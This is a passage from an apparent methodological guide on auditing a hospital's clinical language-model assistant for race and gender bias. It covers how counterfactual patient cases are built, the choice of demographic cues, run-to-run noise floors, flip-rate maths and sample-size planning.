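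Deleting a decisive finding may well change the right answer, but MEDEQUALQA does not score answers. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its reasoning and measured how similar the explanations were when the patient's pronouns changed, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The averages were about 0.85, and the least similar 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. This method avoids relying on an answer key that may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether either explanation was right. A score of 0.85 also means little unless we know how similar two explanations of the identical text would be.

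Writing cases with blanks for race and gender from the start avoids much of the editing needed to change an existing patient's details. *Q-Pain*, by Logé, Ross and colleagues, introduced a set of cases about pain treatment with blanks for race, gender and pronouns. According to Young and Matthews, who reused the set for their pain audit, a clinical expert wrote its 55 cases, and two internal-medicine physicians reviewed a random selection. The cases have no original patient whose pronouns could be left in by mistake, and the writer can leave out details that depend on race or gender. However, large sets are hard to produce this way because an expert has to write every case. Q-Pain also tests treatment decisions, namely whether to offer an opioid and at what dose, rather than diagnosis.

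### Variants written to mislead the model

Xiao and colleagues thought that changing a single word was too weak to expose bias, so they wrote the variants in AMQA, later renamed FairMedQA, to provoke it.

The FairMedQA team began with 1,273 MedQA questions. They used fixed rules and GPT-4o to remove questions that had no patient, needed an image, or had an answer that might depend on the patient's race or sex. They made the remaining 801 cases neutral by changing "man" to "patient" and "his" to "their". They then created six variants of each case, in which the patient was Black, White, female, male, low-income or high-income. The *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026) describes the same structure. Papers give the size of the set as 4,806, which is the number of individual variants (801 × 6). These form 2,403 matched pairs.

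Three language models were used to produce the variants. The first wrote a three-sentence social background for the patient, the second worked it into the case, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, answered the modified case. The first model's prompt included the correct answer and instructions to help or to mislead. For an "unfavorable" background, the instructions were to write text that would "increase the likelihood that the model selects an incorrect answer", if possible by hinting at one of the wrong options. If GPT-4o-mini did not change its answer, the first model could revise the variant up to two more times. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, then checked the whole set and edited fewer than 100 variants.

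In one version of the bladder cancer question, the patient is a White man from an affluent suburb whose care at a leading cancer center included hearing tests. In the other, he is a Black man from a poor part of a city, treated at a community clinic by a changing team of doctors, and his insurance has ruled out certain standard treatments. GPT-4o answered the first version correctly. In the second, it recognized the drug but chose the wrong mechanism.

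These two patients differ in income, clinic and sexual orientation as well as race. The sentence about insurance also affects the medical question, which depends on recognizing a standard drug. The text now suggests that the patient may not have received one, so a doctor could reasonably be less sure of the answer too.

On AMQA, GPT-4.1, the least biased of the five models tested, was 14.9 points less accurate for Black than for White patients and 10.9 points less accurate for women than for men. For Qwen-Max, the gaps were 29.1 and 28.1 points. GPT-4o's gaps were 18.7 points for race and 14.1 for gender on AMQA, compared with 4.2 and 1.5 on the JAMA variants. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that AMQA is better at revealing bias. For FairMedQA, Young and Matthews cite gaps of 3 to 19 points across twelve models.

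Much of the extra gap may instead come from how the team made the variants. The misleading backgrounds would make the question harder whoever the patient was, and repeated tries add to the effect. Suppose each rewording has a 10% chance of making a model miss a question it would otherwise get right, regardless of race. If a program rewrites the Black version up to three times and stops as soon as the model fails, the model will miss 27% of the Black versions (1 − 0.9³). If the program rewrites the White version only once, the model will look 17 points worse for Black patients even though race played no part.

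That inflation should be greatest for the model used for selection, and smaller for other models the more their mistakes differ from that model's. The results are consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini, which was used for selection, had gaps of 32 to 43 points, compared with 11 to 29 for the five models in the main test. GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference.

The set is still useful as a stress test. Real notes about poor patients do mention insurance and missed appointments, and a model that makes mistakes because of such details is worrying. But the average gap on hand-picked hard variants does not estimate the average gap on a hospital's patients. An auditor could find out how much of the gap is due to race by writing each case in four versions, giving both the Black and the White patient each of the two backgrounds. If the errors depend only on the background,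 race isn't the cause.

### Stated race, names or dialect

An auditor also has to decide how to indicate the patient's race or gender. Most medical audits state it directly, as in "a 54-year-old Black man". This is clear and changes little else in the text, but it is also the cue most likely to trigger the caution that models learn in training. A name is subtler and closer to what a real chart contains, but it also hints at age and social class, and a model may not connect it with any race.

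Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for advice about health, salaries and the law. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor. They signaled the user's race in four ways: a stated label, a first name, a past conversation with a real user from that group, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

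| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Almost never |
| Past conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

An audit that uses only names and finds no difference may therefore have tested a model that never detected the patient's race. However, a model's guess about race is an imperfect measure of what affects its answers. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, apparently because it was responding to the wording itself. This is a problem for using dialect as a cue, because translating a question into dialect also changes how the symptoms are described. Dialect also lacks a natural White counterpart, so Tonneau and colleagues had to compare it with plain standard English.

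Different cues led to different conclusions about which group a model favored. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue showed the model favoring Black users while another showed it favoring White users, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor relying on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of the cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

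Many of those estimates rest on hundreds of thousands of prompts, so even a tiny gap can have a narrow confidence interval, and the gaps for names and past conversations were mostly close to zero. A result that most cues agree on could still be wrong, and none of the prompts asked for a diagnosis. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, stating race and giving only names sometimes produced nearly the same result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated the pain of Black men 0.15 points higher than that of White men when the prompt stated race, and 0.14 points higher when it gave only names. Even so, a result from one cue shows only how the model responds to that cue. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the results for each separately.

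Each group also needs more than one name, because a single name can produce a difference that looks like group bias. Young and Matthews gave every group two names in part of their audit, and Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of this difference came from one White male name, Greg Baker. The other patients scored on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, Young and Matthews could not have distinguished the effect of his name from a small bias against White men.

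Two names were enough to reveal the problem, but averaging it out requires more. Q-Pain supplies ten names per group. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three sources. The three lists had few names in common, yet they produced almost identical shifts in the models' answers.

The hospital should indicate race and gender in its test cases the way its assistant will receive that information. If doctors type a one-line summary with the patient's race and sex, stating them directly is realistic. If the assistant reads whole charts, names and pronouns matter as well. Dialect matters when patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

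### Choosing cases that leave room for a gap

Even a flawless variant can fail to show whether race or gender affects the model's diagnosis if the original case is too hard or too easy for the model.

Ahmed and Sadka tested Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model that got 42.7% of the original questions right. Picking at random among four options gives 25%. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so 42.7% accuracy means k is about 24%. Changing the patient's race or gender can't do much harm to accuracy on questions where the model was already picking at random. Suppose a demographic label made the model pick at random on one in ten of the questions it otherwise answers reliably. Its accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points. The same bias would lower the accuracy of a model that scores 80%, for which k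 is 73%, by 5.5 points, so the weaker model would look about a third as biased.

The questions may instead all be easy for a model. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 96.9% of MedQA questions correctly, and o1 is now an old model. A race or gender label is most likely to change an answer when the findings leave room for doubt, and they probably leave little for a model that is nearly always right. A bias could in principle still lower one group's accuracy.

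Outcomes other than accuracy can hit a ceiling too. In all 50 Q-Pain cases that Young and Matthews used, the expert's answer is to offer an opioid, and nine of the 17 model setups they ran on those cases offered one to the White male patient at least 95% of the time. In an early trial with their own cases, the text included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models repeated that number every time, so no difference between patients could appear. Young and Matthews removed the score before the main test. A case that names the disease in passing would have the same effect in an audit of diagnosis.

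Another concern with public exam questions is that the model may have seen them in training. A model that has memorized a question can give the stored answer without weighing the patient's description. Young and Matthews point out, about Q-Pain, that such exposure is the same for every version of a case. Memorization is therefore unlikely to create a gap between patient groups, but it could easily hide one, because a recited answer would be equally correct for every patient.

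New cases avoid this. Young and Matthews wrote six unpublished cases for part of their audit, but they drafted them with a language model and had no clinician review them. A hospital could instead write cases from its own recent records, with identifying details removed. If it uses public questions, it can change a decisive finding so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model gives the new answer. If the model still gives the old one, it may have memorized it.

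The hospital should not keep only the cases that its assistant answered correctly in their original form. The originals would then score 100%, and because some of those answers will have been lucky, the variants would probably score lower even if changing the patient's race or gender had no effect.

### Accepting a variant

A final, easy safeguard is to compare the edited versions with each other as well as with the original. Any edit can affect a model's answers, as the lines added to children's triage records may have done. When Rawat and colleagues added a line describing the patient as African, the accuracy of Llama3-8B fell from 36.3% to 30.5%, and they concluded that the model was heavily biased. But a line describing the patient as Caucasian also lowered accuracy, to 33.1%. More than half of the drop therefore also occurred for White patients, and the difference between the two groups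 was 2.6 points.

A control edit directly measures how much a change in wording alone affects the answers. It changes the wording in the same place and to a similar extent without changing the patient's race, gender or health. Where one variant says "a 54-year-old Black man", the control might say "a 54-year-old left-handed man". If the answers change as often for left-handed patients as for Black ones, the audit has found that the model is sensitive to wording. Xiao and colleagues used neutralized cases as a control of this sort, and removing the original gender and race words made no significant difference to any of their five models.

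The hospital could accept a variant for its audit only if it passes these checks:

1. **Only the label differs.** A program compares the versions word by word and lists every difference. Pronouns and relatives ("her husband") must match the new patient, and no background detail may change along with the label.
2. **The medicine still holds.** The two clinicians reviewing the cases answer the variant without seeing the key or each other's answers. They look in particular at anatomy, pregnancy, laboratory ranges, drug doses and anything that depends on age. If either gives a different answer from the key, the case leaves every comparison that relies on that answer.
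3. **The patient is believable.** A clinician reading the case alone would not notice that someone had edited it.
4. **The text does not give the answer away.** It doesn't name the diagnosis or state the score that the model has to estimate.
5. **The model registers the cue.** In a separate prompt, the auditor asks the model for the patient's race or gender. If it can't tell, a finding of no difference on that cue says little about bias.
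6. **No group depends on one name.** Where names are the cue, each group has several, and the auditor looks at the results for each name.
7. **The set is complete.** Every case exists in a version for each group that the audit compares, plus a control edit. If one version fails a check, the auditor repairs it or drops the whole case.
8. **The model's answers play no part.** Nobody rewrites or discards a variant because of them.

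## Measuring how often the model changes its own answer

The hospital could run each variant once and calculate the flip rate between the Black patient and the White patient. Some of the changes in diagnosis will have nothing to do with race, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The noise floor, also called the instability floor, is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt in which the answer changes.

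### Why one prompt can produce two answers

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the first tokens of two possible diagnoses probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

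The random picks come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Reusing the seed gives the same random numbers, and so the same answer if the model's probabilities are also the same.

A temperature of zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee identical answers, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a common assumption that they do. The model's probabilities can still change slightly between runs. They come from a very large number of sums, which the computer rounds, so the order of addition can affect the totals. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

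*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on how many requests it has. The answer to the hospital's prompt may therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company sent a Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company kept the order of addition the same, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

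These small differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% when Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and server settings. The outputs of models that reason in writing before answering diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

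Auditors can only partly control how often a commercial model changes its answer. Anthropic's developer documentation, hosted on RubyDoc.info, says that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". The temperature setting no longer has any effect in Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, or in later Opus models, according to documentation from the software company Griptape. OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed. But OpenAI still warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

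### How large the noise floor is

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a test program called FairMedAgent to measure the noise floor of clinical decisions, which is how often they change when the same case is rerun. The program takes an invented patient through triage, test ordering, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, with one model call at each stage. The team recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient and whether to offer an opioid. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 16 cases and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs led to different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

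That figure is for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the floor varied widely by decision. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the vagueness of the question may account for some of that floor. All the noise came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. In the other 75, all ten runs agreed. The figures for single decisions are rough because there were only 16 cases. For example, the 95% interval for controlled-substance caution runs from 6% to 30%.

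The team also tested five other models, and tried two ways of reducing the noise.

| Model | One answer, default settings | Majority of five answers | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% |

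An auditor could not have predicted these floors from the models' descriptions. Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are the two smallest models of known size, and they have the lowest and the highest floors. Their default settings also differed, which may explain part of the spread.

Majority voting means running the prompt five times and keeping the most common answer. It reduced Claude Haiku's floor by 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer. If the model answers yes 90% of the time, two single answers differ 18% of the time, but two majority votes differ less than 2% of the time. If it answers yes 60% of the time, voting only lowers the rate from 48% to 43%, and at 50% voting has no effect. If doctors will see a single answer, an audit of majority votes will understate how often the assistant's answers change in use.

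Setting the temperature to zero stopped three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer from changing their own answers. It did not stop gpt-oss-20b, which ran on another company's server, but the model gave different decisions in only 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%), compared with about 10% at a temperature of 1. The server reported 48 different system fingerprints over 400 calls.

Setting the temperature to zero for the audit alone would also test a different system from the one doctors use. Suppose the model chooses between two diagnoses in a single token. If changing the patient's race lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49%, the answer would always change at temperature zero, but at a temperature of 1 there would be only 2 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. A drop from 95% to 55% would never change the answer at temperature zero, but at a temperature of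 1 it would lead to 40 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

None of FairMedAgent's six decisions is a diagnosis, and the later ones include noise from earlier stages. The hospital therefore has to measure how often its own assistant changes its answer on the outcome the hospital is testing.

### Why a real effect can hide in the noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how the flip rate, the noise floor and the true effect are related. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis with probability p when the patient in a case is White and q when the same patient is Black, and that runs are independent.

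1. Two runs of the White version differ if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. The probability is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). This is the White version's noise floor.
2. By the same reasoning, the Black version's noise floor is 2q(1 − q).
3. One run of each version will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or p + q − 2pq. This is the expected flip rate.
4. The average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or p + q − p² − q².
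5. Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which equals (q − p)².

Expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

The true effect is q − p, the change in the probability of a right answer. The formula squares this effect, so an effect of 10 percentage points (0.1) adds only 1 percentage point (0.01) to the flip rate.

For example, if the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first version's floor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and the second's is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Their average is 49%, and the squared effect adds 1 point, so the expected flip rate is 50%. An auditor who had measured the floor only on the first version would also have got 50%, and would miss the ten-point effect. The table shows other combinations.

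| Probability in the first version | Probability in the second version | First version's floor | Second version's floor | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 82% |

A real effect pushes the flip rate below the first version's floor in the third row, while an effect of the same size pushes it 8 points above that floor in the fourth. An auditor therefore needs the floor of both versions. Even then, only a large effect, such as the one in the last row, is clear.

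For a whole set of cases, the same formula applies to the averages, but the assistant's accuracy does not determine its floor. An assistant that is right in 80% of cases has a floor of zero if it always gets the same 80 cases in 100 right, but a floor of 32% if it has an 80% chance of being right in each case.

A flip rate above zero does not prove bias, because a model can also change its answer when it is given the same description twice. On FairMedAgent's decisions, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 Mini would exceed the 15% threshold from Young and Matthews's triage audit even if race and gender had no effect on their answers. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which used four cases with six decisions in each, changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of the 24 decisions. Running the original description a second time flipped 5.

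A flip rate within the floor doesn't prove fairness either, as the example with 0.5 and 0.6 shows. The auditor can detect that effect from the direction of the changes. In 100 such cases, the auditor should expect 20 in which only the first version gets the right diagnosis and 30 in which only the second does. Without an effect, the auditor should expect 25 of each. Both splits total 50, so the expected flip rate is the same with or without the effect.

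McNemar's test (explained in a later section) checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce, and it needs only one run of each version. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases in which the new description raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case. The test detected the effect 94% of the time. When the description raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time. An auditor has to run both versions of each case many times, and estimate the probability of the decision separately for each version, to find effects that cancel out like this.

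### Counting changes over several runs

Reports of noise are comparable only if the studies count changes in the same way. The share of pairs of runs that give different answers is a better measure than the number of cases in which the answer changed at least once, because that number grows with the number of runs. If a model is right 90% of the time on a case, five runs will include at least one disagreement 41% of the time, and ten runs will do so 65% of the time. The expected share of pairs that differ is 18% however many runs there are.

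*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave models tasks in a simulated medical record system and ran each task five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed at least once. On average, 78% of the pairs of runs differed.

In 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark had marked all five runs as failures, so its scores showed no change. Similarly, if the assistant wrongly suggests anxiety for a woman and indigestion for a man, an audit of diagnosis that only records right and wrong will not count a flip. The hospital can save the diagnosis itself and calculate two flip rates, one for the diagnosis and one for whether it was correct, each with its own floor. When the auditor compares which of many diagnoses ranked first, the last term in the formula becomes half the sum of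 the squared changes in each diagnosis's probability.

### Using the same seed for both versions

Using the same random seed for both versions of a case removes some of the noise. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model gives the right diagnosis when the number is below its probability of being right. If that probability is 0.5 for the first version and 0.6 for the second, and both versions use the same number, the answers differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens in 10 cases out of 100, and in all of them only the second version is diagnosed correctly. With separate numbers, only the first version would be diagnosed correctly in 20 cases and only the second in 30, so the auditor would have to find the same ten-case difference among 50 disagreements.

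Real answers contain many tokens, and the benefit of sharing a seed can vanish once the two texts diverge. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews measured how often the answer changed from one patient to another, both when the runs shared a seed and when they used different seeds. For Qwen3.8 27B without written reasoning, the rate with a shared seed was typically about a fifth of the rate with different seeds. The two rates were about equal for every model that reasoned at length. Sharing a seed did not help with GPT-4.1 mini either, and the provider they used for Claude Haiku 4.5 does not accept seeds.

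If an auditor runs different patients with the same seed, the rate of changed answers can't be compared directly with the noise floor, which comes from runs with different seeds. When Young and Matthews stated the patient's race and sex in their own six cases, Ministral 3 14B changed its pain rating in 5% of comparisons between patients that shared a seed, while its noise floor was 35%. The lower rate came from sharing seeds and doesn't show that changing the patient made the model more consistent. With different seeds, the rate between patients was also about 35%. The formula above assumes independent runs, so it applies only to the comparison with different seeds.

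### Running the audit

The hospital can run its test in these steps:

1. Choose the configuration that doctors will use, including the model version, full prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and provider, and keep it fixed. Services that route requests to several providers may switch between them, so the hospital should turn that off. If the provider returns a system fingerprint, save it with each answer.
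2. Start every run as a new conversation, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.
3. Mix the versions in random order and record the time of each run. If all the White patients ran in the morning and all the Black patients in the afternoon, an unannounced update at noon could look like racial bias.
4. Run every version several times, including the control edit, and calculate a separate floor for each version and outcome.
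5. Share seeds between versions if a trial shows that the provider honors them. Use different seeds for repeated runs of one version.
6. Save every answer before scoring it, and count refusals, empty answers and unreadable answers for each group.

The last step matters because failed answers can distort a comparison. Suppose the assistant would be right for 80 of 100 patients in each group but refuses to answer for ten Black patients whom it would have misdiagnosed. If the auditor drops those ten, the assistant's accuracy for Black patients becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%, and it appears to favor them by 9 points. In the pain audit, 70 of 58,080 answers were invalid, mostly because the model had used up its allowed length on reasoning. Young and Matthews found no sign that the failures depended on the patient's race or sex, although with so few failures, they could have detected only a large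 imbalance.

An auditor who rewords a prompt after a refusal has to rerun every version with the new wording. In the FairMedAgent pilot, the model declined a prescribing prompt for the original patient, and the replacement prompt included an extra explanation that the cases were invented. The other patients' prompts did not include it, so Bellibatlu and colleagues could not attribute any change in the two prescribing decisions to the patient's description, and even the count of 5 flips in 24 was unreliable.

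Testing a different copy of the model from the one a hospital uses is not enough, because the two may prescribe differently. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a more precise copy through an online provider. The two copies rated pain almost identically, but the online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause.

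With 100 cases, two versions of each case and ten runs of each version, the hospital would collect 2,000 answers. This need not cost much. Young and Matthews collected 3,120 short answers from each paid online configuration for between $0.07 and $6.81, though prompts containing whole patient charts would cost more. The repeated runs make the estimates for those 100 cases more precise but do not add new cases.

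## Working out how many cases are needed

The hospital's plan of 100 cases with ten runs of each version would produce 2,000 answers, but the hospital cannot tell from that total how small a difference the audit can find. An auditor can start from the smallest gap worth finding and calculate how many cases are needed to detect it. If the number of cases is already fixed, the auditor can instead calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap the audit would detect with 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, suggests using this calculation to decide whether a test is worth running.

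### Two separate groups of patients

When the hospital compares real Black patients with real White patients, the sample size follows in four steps.

1. With n patients in each group and accuracy p, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/n.
2. At the 5% level, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap d in a bell-shaped curve, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so d = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
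4. Squaring both sides gives d² = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/n, and solving for n gives the sample size.

n per group = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The assistant is right in 80% of cases, so 2p(1 − p) is 0.32. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.05², or about 1,000 patients per group, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 6,300. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample. For the hospital's first sample of 100 patients per group, the same formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 16 points.

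The number of patients needed also depends on the assistant's accuracy. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 patients per group if the assistant is right half the time, but only about 300 if it is right 95% of the time, because its answers then vary less. However, a 5-point drop from 95% doubles the number of wrong diagnoses, so the hospital would probably want to detect a smaller gap, which would take more patients.

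### Two versions of the same case

In a label-swap test, each case produces a pair of answers. A discordant pair is a case that the assistant gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Score a case 1 if only the White version is right, −1 if only the Black version is right, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is the gap d. The square of the score is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other case, so its average is the share of discordant pairs, D. The variance of the score is D − d², which is close to D when the gap is small. Putting D/n in place of 2p(1 − p)/n in the steps above gives:

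n cases = 7.84 × D / d², approximately

If 8% of pairs are discordant, a 5-point gap needs about 250 cases and a 2-point gap about 1,570.

The two formulas are closely related. If the hospital matched each Black patient with an unrelated White patient, the assistant would be right for exactly one of the two in 2p(1 − p), or 32%, of pairs. Much of this disagreement would arise because one patient's illness is harder to recognize than the other's. Using two versions of the same story removes this source of disagreement. Pairing therefore reduces the share of discordant pairs from 32% to 8%, and the number of pairs needed falls by the same factor of four. Each case also supplies both patients, so 250 cases can replace 2,000 patient records.

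| True gap | Real patients, per group | Cases, 8% discordant | Cases, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 250 | 630 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 700 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1,570 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 25,100 | 6,300 | 15,700 |

Pairing helps less when a model often changes its own answer. An assistant with an 80% chance of being right in every case would produce 32% discordant pairs even with no bias, and pairing would remove no variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is about half the variance without pairing, and at 80% accuracy it means roughly 16% discordant pairs. Wang compared two different models answering the same question. One model given two versions of a story should give the same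 answer more often, but the hospital has to measure this.

A pilot can estimate the share of discordant pairs. Suppose the hospital runs both versions of 50 cases once and finds four discordant pairs, or 8%. The 95% interval is about 3% to 19%, and at 19%, detecting the 5-point gap would take about 590 cases instead of the 250 needed at 8%. If a pilot of 200 cases finds 16 discordant pairs, the interval narrows to about 5% to 13%, and at 13% the study would need about 400 cases. Planning for a figure near the upper end of the interval is safer than using the pilot's own estimate.

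These are Wilson intervals, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend for small samples. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, has zero width when every result is the same. If a pilot of 50 cases had no discordant pairs, planning from that interval would imply that the main audit needs no cases. The Wilson interval for the same pilot would include discordant shares of up to 7%.

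The gap to look for should be the smallest one that would matter to patients. The pilot should not be used to set this gap as well, because 50 cases give far too rough an estimate of it.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running each version several times brings down some of the variance but not all of it. With K cases and m runs of each version, the variance of the estimated gap is:

variance = (t² + 2s²/m) / K

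Here t is the standard deviation of the true effect between cases. For example, changing the patient's race might lower the chance of a right diagnosis by 15 percentage points in one case and raise it by 5 in another. The term s² is the variance between runs of the same version of a case. An answer that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is half its noise floor, so 2s² is the average noise floor for correctness. More runs reduce the contribution of 2s² but not that of t², because rerunning the same cases gives no information about how the effect would differ in cases the hospital never wrote.

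Suppose t is 0.10 and s² is 0.10, which corresponds to a noise floor of 20%. The table gives the minimum detectable difference, which is 2.80 times the square root of the variance.

| Cases | 1 run per version | 3 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8 points | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 8.1 points | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With the hospital's 100 cases, running each version ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.8 points to 4.9. Adding more runs can't lower it below 2.8 without more cases. Because this assistant is noisier than the earlier one, 250 cases with single runs can detect only an 8-point gap, compared with 5 points earlier. With one run per version, t² + 2s² equals the discordant share (apart from the small d² term), which is 21% here and was 8% earlier.

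The hospital can estimate both quantities from a pilot with repeated runs. It calculates the gap in each case, takes the variance of those gaps, and subtracts the part due to noise. If the variance is 0.03 over ten runs and s² is 0.10, noise accounts for 0.02, so t² is 0.01.

Miller derives the same formula in different notation, where n is the number of questions and K the number of repeats. In an example comparing two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More repeats can lower it only to about 6.6 points. This limit is higher than the hospital's because the difference between two models varies more from question to question than the difference between one model's answers for two patients varies from case to case.

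In real results from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. A true gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detected with 80% power.

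If the only limit is the number of answers, adding cases works better than repeating them. Running 1,000 cases once takes the same 2,000 answers as running 100 cases ten times, but can detect a difference of 4.1 points rather than 4.9. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using fixed budgets on a general-knowledge test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then rewording prompts.

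Cases cost more than answers, though, when clinicians have to check each case. If a case costs c times as much as an answer, the most efficient number of runs is (s/t) × √c. With the values above, that is ten runs if a case costs ten times as much as an answer. The real ratio is probably much higher, since two clinicians' time costs dollars and a short answer often costs less than a cent. It then makes sense to run each version ten or more times, as long as the hospital doesn't count the repeated answers as separate cases.

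That mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet with one row per answer. If the hospital ran each version of its 100 cases 100 times and analyzed the result as 10,000 independent pairs, it would calculate a minimum detectable difference of 1.3 points, when the true figure is 3.1. The simplest way to avoid this is to average the runs within each case, then do all the statistics on the 100 averages.

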